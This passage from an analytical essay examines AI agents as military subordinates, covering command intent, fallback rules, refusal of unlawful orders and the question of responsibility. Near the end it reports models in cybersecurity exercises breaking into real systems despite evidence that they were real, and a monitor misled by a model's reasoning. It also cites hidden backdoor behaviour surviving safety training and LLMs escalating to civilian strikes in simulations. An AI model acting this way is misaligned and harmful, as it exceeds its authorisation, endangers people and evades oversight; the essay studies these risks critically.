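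Part of this objection has a good answer. Armies punish soldiers partly to keep other soldiers within the rules, and engineers can pursue that aim by testing a machine thousands of times, blocking some actions altogether and withdrawing every copy if one misbehaves. But punishment also makes somebody answer for a wrong, which testing cannot do. The commander would have to answer instead and, as Nichols points out, would have more subordinates than ever and fewer people to share the burden. Whether courts could hold that commander liable is a separate problem.

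Machines cannot return a commander's trust either, but this may matter less than it seems. Human subordinates need to trust their superiors because taking initiative is risky for them. A captain who expects blame for an honest mistake will wait for orders. A machine has no career to protect, so it can take initiative without that trust.

The harder problem is how far the commander can trust the machine. A sergeant who can lead a night patrol can presumably also read a map, but AI abilities are much more uneven. Nichols cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task. This is sensible, but a broad mission will eventually include a task that nobody tested.

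Soldiers may also trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm. The platoon might mistake this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a dog.

### Who interprets the order

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, worry about emergent behaviour, meaning actions that nobody programmed or anticipated. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), they call such behaviour "insubordination by algorithm" when it goes beyond what the commander intended.

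Mission command exists to encourage some kinds of unexpected behaviour in subordinates, such as the lieutenant's decision to give up on the bridge and find a ford. Unexpected behaviour becomes a problem when the machine follows the letter of its orders in a way the commander would never have accepted. The drone in the valley might stay away from the school and obey every other limit, yet prevent rocket launches by destroying the only road, which also brings food to the villages beyond.

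Annett and Giordano also value human commanders because they can slow the fighting down. If both sides field machines built for speed, the machines may respond to each other's moves until the fighting escalates beyond anyone's control. A stopping condition could help, but only if somebody foresaw the danger.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, raises a deeper objection to agents built on large language models. These agents interpret their instructions and decide what further information to collect and when to ask a person for help. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting aircraft, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Even if engineers write a rule about when to consult a human, the model may have to interpret that rule.

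Davidovic proposes a modest minimum requirement that human judgement be a key part of the explanation for what happened. If investigators ask why a missile hit one truck and not another, a person's reasoning should be among the main answers. With these agents, Davidovic argues, the main explanation is how the software interpreted its goal and sorted the evidence. The agent's memory adds to the difficulty, because something it recorded weeks earlier might lead it to respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. Nobody could easily tell whether the agent had information the observer lacked or had made a mistake.

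One reply is that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they design and test the agent and write its orders. Davidovic accepts that this is sometimes enough but thinks that judgement too far removed from the result no longer explains it. Real-time supervision would not solve this problem, because the agent handles too much information for a person to follow without another AI to interpret it.

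Davidovic also does not think it is enough for a person to approve the final strike. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission explains why they are wrong. An agent that selects a commander's evidence has a similar influence. The objection therefore also applies to the adjunct model, and Davidovic's main examples are agents that combine intelligence for human commanders.

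Human subordinates also interpret orders, as defenders of machine subordinates could point out. When a captain attacks the wrong farmhouse, the colonel's intent explains only part of what happened. The captain's judgement explains much of the rest, and the captain is a person who can answer for it, so Davidovic's minimum is met. If an AI takes the captain's place, no human judgement explains that part of what happened.

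This problem is more serious when the mission leaves more for the machine to decide. The evacuation vehicle chose how to get around a tree, but the commander's decisions determined nearly everything important about its journey. The order "Prevent launches from the valley" leaves far more to the machine, including whom to kill. A reasonable test is whether the commander would accept every action that the limits allow. If so, the commander's judgement still governs the outcome, even though the machine picks the method. For missions that involve killing, it is hard to write limits that pass this test and still leave the machine much to choose.

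Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic. One proposed safeguard is to keep some controls outside the language model. For example, a simple, separate program could block any weapon release within a fixed distance of the school, however the agent interpreted its mission.

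### Writing the intent into the software

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano propose "synthesized command". Machines would have much more freedom to gather intelligence than to choose and attack targets, which would require a person to evaluate and approve each action immediately. Responsibility would fall on three groups. Engineers would write the underlying logic, commanders would set the mission and its ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field could override or halt the system.

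By May 2026 their emphasis had changed. They also wrote *Synthesized Command & Control*, the Breaking Defense opinion article that objects to pausing for human input. The article calls human approval of every lethal action an answer that is "as obvious as it is wrong", and proposes instead to express the commander's intent as constraints and weights that apply throughout the operation.

Annett and Giordano represent a machine's behaviour as a frequency spectrum, *A*(*f*). The low frequencies contain what changes slowly, such as the mission's purpose and legal limits, and the high frequencies contain what changes fast, such as reactions to a sudden threat. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), determines how strongly each frequency affects what the machine does. A commander might turn down the high frequencies near a town, so that a drone is slow to shoot back, and turn them up over open sea.

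The spectrum helps show how control could continue without constant approvals, but it is far from a design. The article does not explain how to measure a decision's frequency, and it uses *S*(*f*) for the machine's resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. A more basic problem is that some limits should never be a matter of degree. A ban on attacking a clinic should not weaken because other considerations have become stronger.

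It is also unclear who would be in command. In ordinary mission command, the commander writes the intent for the operation at hand. If engineers have to translate that intent into weights, they make some of the commander's choices, possibly months earlier and without knowing where the war will be fought.

### When every copy has the same fault

A hundred drones may run the same model and so make the same mistakes, whereas human subordinates make different ones. Nichols argues that one agent's failure can affect a thousand others, unlike one soldier's bad day.

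Suppose an army sends out 100 drones every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. On average, one drone fails per day. If the faults are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one drone will fail on a given day, but the chance that ten or more will fail is only about one in 13 million. If the drones are identical and the same trigger affects them all, then on average all 100 fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99.

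| | Average failures per day | Chance of no failures | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent faults** | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| **One-tenth of the risk shared** | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Two different models, 50 drones each** | 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| **Identical faults** | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

These fleets have the same average failure rate, so an army that compared only averages would miss the difference in risk. Over 100 days, the fleet of identical drones has a 63 per cent chance of at least one day on which every drone fails. It would still seem safer in a short trial, because it would probably get through a month without a single failure.

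Real fleets would fall somewhere in between, because copies of the same model see different things. But even in the row where only one-tenth of the risk is shared, all 100 drones would fail together on one day in a thousand, which practically never happens when faults are independent.

The calculation also holds only if the trigger occurs by chance. An enemy who discovers the trigger can produce it deliberately, perhaps by painting a certain pattern on a roof, turning a 1 per cent risk into a near certainty on the day they choose. Testing might not reveal the fault. Nichols cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to have hidden behaviour that survived safety training.

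One advantage of identical copies is that engineers who find a fault in one can correct it in all of them. An army cannot retrain 100 officers so easily. Using several different models would also limit the damage, as the table shows, provided the models do not share a weakness, but the commander would then have to learn the habits of several kinds of subordinate.

### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers must refuse a clearly criminal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty protects civilians partly because a massacre usually requires many people, any of whom may refuse or report it. A commander with 100 obedient machines would need nobody else's consent, which is a strong reason to want machines that can refuse.

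The June 2026 White House memorandum requires autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect involves choosing whether to follow a rule, and he thinks subordinates have that choice but tools do not. Officials may have meant only that the systems should obey. But if Nichols is right that an AI subordinate has such a choice, its designers must decide what it should do if ordered to commit a crime.

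The main difficulty with letting a machine refuse unlawful orders is that most orders are lawful, so even a very good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 orders are unlawful. A machine that recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of lawful orders would refuse nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. Some of those 100 refusals could get soldiers killed, and identical machines might all refuse at once. An enemy could also provoke refusals, for example by playing recordings of children near a gun position.

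This is a good argument against letting a machine's refusal be final, but not against letting the machine object. It could decline to act until a named officer, preferably not the one who gave the order, has reviewed the objection and confirmed the order in a permanent record. Stopping nine crimes in 10,000 orders seems well worth about 109 extra checks. The arrangement would not stop two officers who were both determined to commit a crime, but they could not claim that nobody had warned them.

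Treating AI as a subordinate works less well when the machine cannot reach its commander. An order that was lawful when given may become unlawful hours later because families have taken shelter in the target building. The machine should then hold fire, even though it will sometimes be wrong and let a real launcher escape. The duty to refuse unlawful orders would still belong to people, since a machine cannot be held responsible for neglecting it. They would have to build machines that object to such orders, and they would have to take the objections seriously.

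### Ten people and a unit of agents

Nichols wants the Pentagon to test AI subordinates on a small scale. About half a dozen officers who understand both AI agents and mission command would each lead a unit for a year, on real missions. Each unit would have ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical officer to certify the agents, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. Agents would do the rest of the work. The lawyer would help set authorities and boundaries before each mission, and the noncommissioned officers would turn the commander's intent into standards for the agents.

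The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and might later take on other work that does not involve physical force. Nichols would stop short of lethal force, and is especially wary of a British officer's past suggestion that a robot could be a corporal in charge of human soldiers. Each unit would keep records of its model versions, mission orders, the tasks agents gave one another and every human intervention. It would also report how many agents it had, whose authority they acted under, and how many of their tasks no human had written.

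His own experience comes from running dozens of agents as a hobby since 2023, on computers in his basement in Maryland. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware to buy before scalpers get it, and he loses money when they fail. He admits that "nobody audits me but me" and that this experience does not translate to a fight.

The pilots would be a much better test, particularly if the organisers cut the units' communications and compared the agents' choices with what the commander would have wanted. Success in cyber operations would still show little about how the agents would handle decisions to kill, because a commander can often undo a mistake in a computer network. But an attack on the wrong network could shut down a hospital. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not cover the units' first operations, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

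### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is already reorganising for autonomous weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and develop forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, and that the services are creating new career paths for people who work with them. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

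A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The Senate Armed Services Committee had earlier voted 18 to 9 for a bill that could create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Nichols. That proposal leaves out autonomous cyber operations, where Nichols would like to begin.

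Despite its name, the new command does not commit the Pentagon to the subordinate model. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and adapt them quickly. A four-star officer could lead it even if soldiers flew every drone by remote control. But its new specialists will need training and doctrine, which could determine whether they learn to operate machines or to command them.

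### When machines direct people

A machine that can divide its mission into parts might one day assign some of them to people. The chain of command would then run from a human commander through a machine to human soldiers, as it would under Nichols's robot corporal.

Military writers call a team in which people direct machines a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect future teams to be more like minotaurs, which have a bull's head and a human body. In these teams, people act under the control, supervision or command of AI. In a later podcast, Henschke says the AI makes the decisions while people do "the dirty work out in the field".

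According to Hepworth and colleagues' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), a survey study by Paul Lushenko (US Army War College) and Sparrow, found that American cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where the machines gave direction. The survey is useful evidence of what future officers think, but it cannot show how they would behave after months of good directions from a machine.

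Their reluctance might not last. In the podcast, Lushenko says the research found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. Henschke warns that being willing to trust a machine doesn't make it trustworthy. Sparrow adds that people who grow up with a technology may stop noticing its dangers.

An army whose soldiers take orders from an AI may find it harder to win over the local population. Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied country why he is there, and hearing that a computer sent him. Henschke would teach soldiers when to question an AI's commands, much as armies have taught them the laws of war. But a soldier who doubts an officer's order can usually ask the officer what it is for. If the order comes from a machine, the soldier needs to be able to reach a human commander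 who knows the reason for the order and has the authority to change it.

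## Unexpected situations and improvisation

People usually need to change an order because the situation differs from what the person who gave it expected. Breaking Defense (2019) notes that intelligence is never entirely accurate, conditions keep changing and links to headquarters fail, which is why mission command leaves junior leaders room to improvise. An AI that took over some of their work would have to improvise too.

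### Three abilities

Improvising means acting well when the plan no longer fits and nobody has supplied another. It can require noticing a problem, finding a new method and revising the goal. A lieutenant who sees fresh cracks in a bridge's supports and finds a ford instead has done the first two. If refugees at the ford then report that the enemy has left the town the company was going to attack, and that rising water has stranded hundreds of people, the attack has lost its point. The lieutenant may then revise the goal and decide that the company should rescue the stranded people.

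A person or machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A machine that is very good at finding fords might still drive a convoy onto the bridge because it didn't notice the cracks.

Revising the goal is the hardest of the three to delegate. The lieutenant can judge a new method by whether it serves the goal, in this case whether the ford gets the company across. A new goal has to serve a higher one, such as the purpose of the whole campaign, which a subordinate may know only in part. Choosing a new goal also means deciding how much different outcomes matter, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, so the choice belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. Mistakes are also harder to spot, because a machine that adopts the wrong goal may pursue it competently and report success.

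Commanders can delegate part of this ability more safely by letting a machine abandon a goal but not choose a new one, as stopping conditions already do. But stopping is not always enough, because a lieutenant who only called off the attack would leave the refugees in the water.

### The argument from abduction

Some scholars think machines cannot improvise in war at all, because they lack abduction, the kind of reasoning that starts from a puzzling fact and looks for the explanation that would best account for it. Logicians distinguish abduction from deduction and induction. By deduction, if every launcher of a certain type has eight wheels and this truck is one, it has eight wheels. By induction, if 90 of the last 100 trucks with tubes on the back were launchers, the next one probably is too. In an example of abduction from Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent*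 (2018), satellites detect unusual troop movements and an analyst works out what the adversary probably intends. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) calls abduction the most commonly used type of inference in intelligence.

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that decisions in war require abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can replace the other. It concludes that more data or computing power will not make AI very useful in command, even at the tactical level.

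Their premise about war seems right for surprises. Knowing that 90 out of 100 such trucks were launchers does not explain why this one has parked beside a clinic. The premise is less convincing for the many routine decisions that commanders also make.

The premise about machines is weaker, because it describes how engineers train a system, which does not establish what the trained system can do. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI, and in a note they place general AI in science fiction. Language models now routinely propose explanations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had several of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One model attributed the mismatch between its opponent's announcements and actions to "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", then assumed deception. This inference has the form of abduction, regardless of what produced it.

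A language model's output may have only the form of reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, contrast the "stochastic nature" of language models with their "abductive appearance". The retired Australian air marshal John Harvey, in *From aye, aye to AI*, similarly argues that a model makes a recommendation because its words are statistically probable, and that fluency is not evidence of understanding.

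Armies can test whether a machine's explanation is correct and whether the machine drops it when a new fact contradicts it. A commander has more reason to care about both than about what the underlying process really is.

### Boyd's orientation and Clausewitz's friction

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Armies often take the loop to mean that the faster side wins, which makes automation attractive. Johnson thinks this misses the most important step, orientation, in which people interpret what they see through their culture, experience and inherited instincts. Boyd thought orientation shaped all the other steps, so a force that observes and acts faster without it may only make mistakes sooner.

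Johnson combines this with Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, the accumulation of accidents, confusion and bad information that makes simple things difficult in war. Clausewitz also wrote that war is directed at "an animate object that reacts". Past data are a poor guide to such an enemy, who is trying to do something that is not in them. Johnson doubts that armies can avoid the problem by confining AI to small tactical decisions, because a minor clash can have strategic consequences in a tightly connected conflict. He admits that human decisions are far from perfect in these conditions, but argues that experience, emotion and culture give people "a sporting chance".

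The point about a reacting enemy is strong and does not depend on the state of technology. The point about orientation does not fully support Johnson's conclusion. Machines may lack inherited instincts, but a language model also interprets new facts against a background acquired in training. In Payne's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately and GPT-5.2 was projecting its own way of playing onto its opponent.

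So a machine can have an orientation, including a bad one. In practice, a commander will have trouble judging it, because he knows roughly what experiences shaped a captain but has little idea what shaped the model.

### Why proofs are easier to trust than plans

By late 2026, AI had produced original proofs of mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Machines can therefore find new methods, at least in mathematics. This undermines the broader claim that a system trained on past work can only rearrange it, as well as Wilcox and Metcalf's view that language models cannot have insights without a precedent.

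Mathematical proofs are easier to test than military plans, however. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and nobody is trying to make a false proof look valid. A commander often learns whether a plan was good only after people have died carrying it out, and sometimes not even then, because the enemy may have withdrawn for other reasons.

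The value of inventing many plans depends on how well they are checked. Suppose an AI invents 1,000 plans and only one is good. A perfect check would find it. But suppose the check is a simulation that always passes a good plan and also passes 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 50 bad plans pass along with the good one, so a commander who picks one at random has about a 2 per cent chance of getting the good plan. Inventing 10,000 plans does not improve that chance if the proportion of good ones stays the same. The commander needs a better check, and an enemy who knows how the simulation scores plans can make the check less reliable.

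Some military problems allow a quick and reliable check of whether a solution works. Driving a detour soon shows whether it is passable, and climbing soon shows whether a drone can regain its radio link. AI inventiveness should carry over to these cases fairly well. It is much less likely to carry over to a plan for frightening an enemy into retreat, because the plan's success depends on what the enemy believes.

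### Petrov and the missiles that were not there

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when a computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it reported several more. The crew checked the hardware and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre above his that he thought the alarm was false, and he was right. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

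*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws Petrov's reasons from Petrov's own account. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. He did not believe the Americans would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and false alarms happened.

Petrov's case is a good example of noticing. He worked out that he was facing a faulty warning system rather than an attack, partly from knowledge of how wars start, which did not come from the satellites. He didn't have to invent a method or revise a goal.

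Engineers could easily write a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, once somebody had thought of it. A current language model could probably give all three of Petrov's reasons, but that would be weak evidence that it could have worked them out itself, because his story is famous and almost certainly in its training data. A fair test would need a false alarm whose cause nobody had written about.

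Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly, though people often say so. According to Podvig, the alarm seems to have gone up the chain automatically, and officers higher up would probably have recognised it as false anyway. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. At most, its leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

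Petrov's example also cannot show how reliably people recognise a false alarm. He believed that most of his colleagues would have begun a war, according to the book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, and he was the only officer at the station with a civilian education. He may have underrated them. In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty Soviet missile command centres to go on combat alert, and Podvig reports that the staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

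American officers did worse on 3 June 1980. A faulty computer chip worth 47 cents made a display at Strategic Air Command show two incoming missiles, then 200, although satellites and radars had detected nothing. Bomber crews started their engines. About 25 minutes into the incident, staff at every command post were convinced that the data were false, but officers still raised the alert level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault returned and the crews ran to their aircraft again.

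*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the website of Podvig's research project, concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had noticed that something was wrong, but their checklists listed nothing they could do about it. The post suggests that an option for operators who distrusted the display might have helped. In an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Petrov recalls that no rule limited how long he could think, though he knew that every second of delay used up valuable time.

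### Language models in simulated crises

Payne's simulations come closer to testing surprise, because one of the players changed its behaviour without warning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice.

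In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games and lost all four of those it played against the other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Its opponents' forecasts had adapted to its earlier restraint and were slow to change. In one game, Gemini's reasoning noted that GPT-5.2's record of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, yet Gemini forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 then destroyed it. The American officers in 1980 similarly failed to use the sign that mattered, though they erred in the other direction.

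The models were worst at making concessions. The list of possible actions included eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most conciliatory choice they made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne wonders whether training has made models unable to capitulate, or whether they treat every concession as fatal to their reputation.

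The game's design is another possible explanation. It cast the models as leaders of superpowers and ended with a winner, so the models may have treated conceding as playing badly. No people played the same scenarios for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. The result still gives reason to doubt that an AI commander would stop when it should, because leaders in real wars are also tempted to treat every concession as a defeat.

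*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined whether models stay within legal and moral limits as a crisis develops. Older models played nations in 90 simulated conflicts of 14 turns each, choosing three actions per turn from a list of 30. Some actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and some were strikes on "dual-use" sites like railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall gave each strike an expected civilian death toll, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind.

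| | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3.1** | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| **GPT-4o** | About one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| **Gemini-2.5** | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The rise over time is the most relevant finding here, because unexpected situations often develop gradually. By the twelfth turn, a strike that a model would not have chosen on the first may seem a small step from what both sides have already done. Human leaders also escalate gradually, and the benchmark cannot show whether they would have escalated less. Drinkall also concedes that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were military strikes. The differences between the models are more useful to a buyer,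 because all of them faced the same crisis and one attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as another.

### Told it was a simulation

In simulated wars, models can at least guess that nobody will die. By contrast, in the incidents at Anthropic that Nichols cites, models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that their prompts described as simulated.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed this largely to the false briefing and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, Anthropic revised that view after a fuller assessment that also covered a fourth incident. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real, and the company concluded that they had interpreted it in ways that let them continue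 and had pursued the task recklessly.

Investigators took the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed it, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was therefore able to notice, but having a task and a long history of working on it seems to have made it less likely to do so. When the investigators strengthened the evidence, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

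The other models failed in different ways. One eventually realised that its target was real and stopped, but when investigators reran the episode, it usually carried on. Another recognised a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. It was significantly less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised this. In a reconstruction, newer models took a seriously harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

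These exercises involved breaking into computers, and a model with orders to attack may behave differently from one doing ordinary work. But a military subordinate would also have orders to attack. A drone briefed that a valley has no civilians would be in a similar position if it detected a child's bicycle there.

Before a drone fires, a fresh copy of the model, given no information about the mission, could describe what is in the picture. It should see the picture itself and not the first model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The Patriot crews in 2003 also had little to go on except the machine's interpretation. A second copy would be only a partial remedy, because it could share the first one's blind spots.

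### The launcher beside the clinic

Suppose the company in the village has sent its drone over the valley again, and the enemy jams the link. While nobody at the company can see the video, the truck moves and parks beside a small clinic that isn't on any map. Several people come out and wave a white cloth at the drone. The rocket crew may be surrendering, the clinic's staff may be begging not to be shot, or the crew may have sent them out as a trick.

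If the AI is a tool, it can't help, because it has no picture to analyse. The drone follows the routine its operator set for a lost link, such as flying home. No drone attacks the clinic, but the soldiers don't learn that it exists. They lack information but can still improvise by moving people into cellars, sending a second drone or asking a neighbouring unit to look.

If the AI is an adviser at the company's headquarters, an old recommendation may be worse than none. The screen could still show an 80 per cent chance of a launcher, no civilians nearby and advice to strike, all of which was reasonable ten minutes ago, when the truck was in an empty field. If the company commander relies on that advice and orders artillery fire at the truck's new position after a tip from a villager, the shells will hit the clinic. The software should show how old its information is and withdraw outdated advice.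 US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) makes the general point that faster computation alone will not give an army the advantage, and that the army's systems should "expose uncertainty".

When the AI is a subordinate, the drone is the only member of the force that can see the clinic. Its orders forbid strikes near the school but do not mention clinics, so they would technically permit a strike. The drone first has to recognize that the clinic matters for the same reason as the school, and that the cloth might mean surrender. It can then look for another method, such as following the truck if it leaves or climbing until it regains the link. But a drone cannot take prisoners, and protecting the people with the cloth instead of attacking the launcher would be a new goal. It should hold fire and try to reach someone who can make that decision.

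Waiting carries a risk. Suppose the drone needs 20 minutes to restore the link, there is a 10 per cent chance that the launcher fires in that time, and a salvo would kill five people on average. Waiting would then lead to an average of 0.5 deaths. A strike would kill the six people beside the truck. Even if there were only a one-in-four chance that they were harmless, a strike would lead to an average of 1.5 innocent deaths, so waiting is better.

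The drone should still hold fire if the launcher is aimed at a crowded market, even though the calculation of expected deaths now favours a strike. With a 60 per cent chance that the launcher fires and 20 likely deaths if it does, waiting means 12 expected deaths.

One reason is that the figures come from the same machine whose assessment of the situation is in doubt. The commander also didn't consider the clinic when writing the order. And the law protects medical staff and people who surrender, whatever the figures are. People in the market may die because of this rule, and whoever writes it should accept that beforehand.

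An enemy who sees the rule work will park every launcher beside a clinic and hang out a white sheet. The commander should respond by changing the next mission, perhaps by catching launchers on the road or sending soldiers who can accept a surrender, rather than by letting the drone decide for itself to ignore white cloths.

### Stop, return, ask or continue

Designers have to choose in advance what a machine does when it is unsure or alone. The four basic fallback rules suit different cases:

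| Rule | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | The next step could do irreversible harm and waiting is fairly safe | Stopping is itself dangerous, as for a vehicle on an exposed road |
| **Return** | The task makes no sense without contact, or fuel is low | A casualty needs to go the other way, or the enemy can follow the machine home |
| **Ask** | The link works and a person can answer in time | The enemy is jamming, a transmission would reveal the machine's position, or hundreds of machines ask at once |
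| **Continue** | The task is harmless or reversible and the situation still matches the order | The machine is about to use force and the surroundings have changed |

A machine can follow several of these rules at once, because they can apply to different functions. Over the clinic, the drone should hold its fire, keep its camera running, keep requesting instructions by radio, and return before it runs out of fuel. A supply truck that meets the same people with the same cloth might stop and wait, while the evacuation vehicle with a wounded soldier aboard should probably drive around them.

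The rule for the weapon should not depend on the model's estimate of how unusual the situation is, since a model that has misread the situation will not flag it as unusual. Harvey also wants fixed controls outside the language model, including set points at which a person must take responsibility for the decision. Such controls cannot recognise every white cloth, but they can lock the weapon whenever the link is down and the target has moved since a person last saw it. This lock would also block some good strikes.

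Soviet planners faced the most extreme case of lost communication, a nuclear attack that killed the country's leaders. Podvig describes a reserve command post that could order retaliation, but only if the leadership had already issued the preliminary command, nuclear explosions had occurred, and it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Officials in the 1980s discussed making the final step automatic, an arrangement often called the Dead Hand. The idea did not win enough support and was never put into operation, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

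The Soviet Union could be this cautious because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. According to one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but planners considered that enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Similarly, deeper shelters, a second drone to relay the signal, or a patrol near the valley would let the drone hold fire for longer with less risk to the company in the village that it is meant to protect.

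## Who answers when AI is involved in a killing

Even a drone that nearly always holds fire near clinics may someday hit one. People will then ask who is responsible, and "responsible" can mean four different things.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, or at least owes the victims an explanation. Criminal liability is narrower, because a court must find that a person broke a particular law, usually with a guilty mind. A commander's accountability to superiors requires no crime and sometimes no fault. General Votel answered for the 2017 raid in Yemen in this sense, and a navy may relieve a captain of command for a grounding that happened while he was asleep. Under international law, a state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty.

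An officer may lose a command without having committed a crime, and a government may owe compensation for deaths that were nobody's fault. Philosophers who write about AI and killing mostly discuss moral responsibility, so their conclusions do not directly apply in court.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

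A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly say that nobody could have predicted this. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

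An army can remove this cause by freezing a model before certifying it. But a frozen model can still surprise its makers when its inputs are unlike its training data.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The argument has five premises:

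1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin.
2. Programmers who were not negligent are not responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
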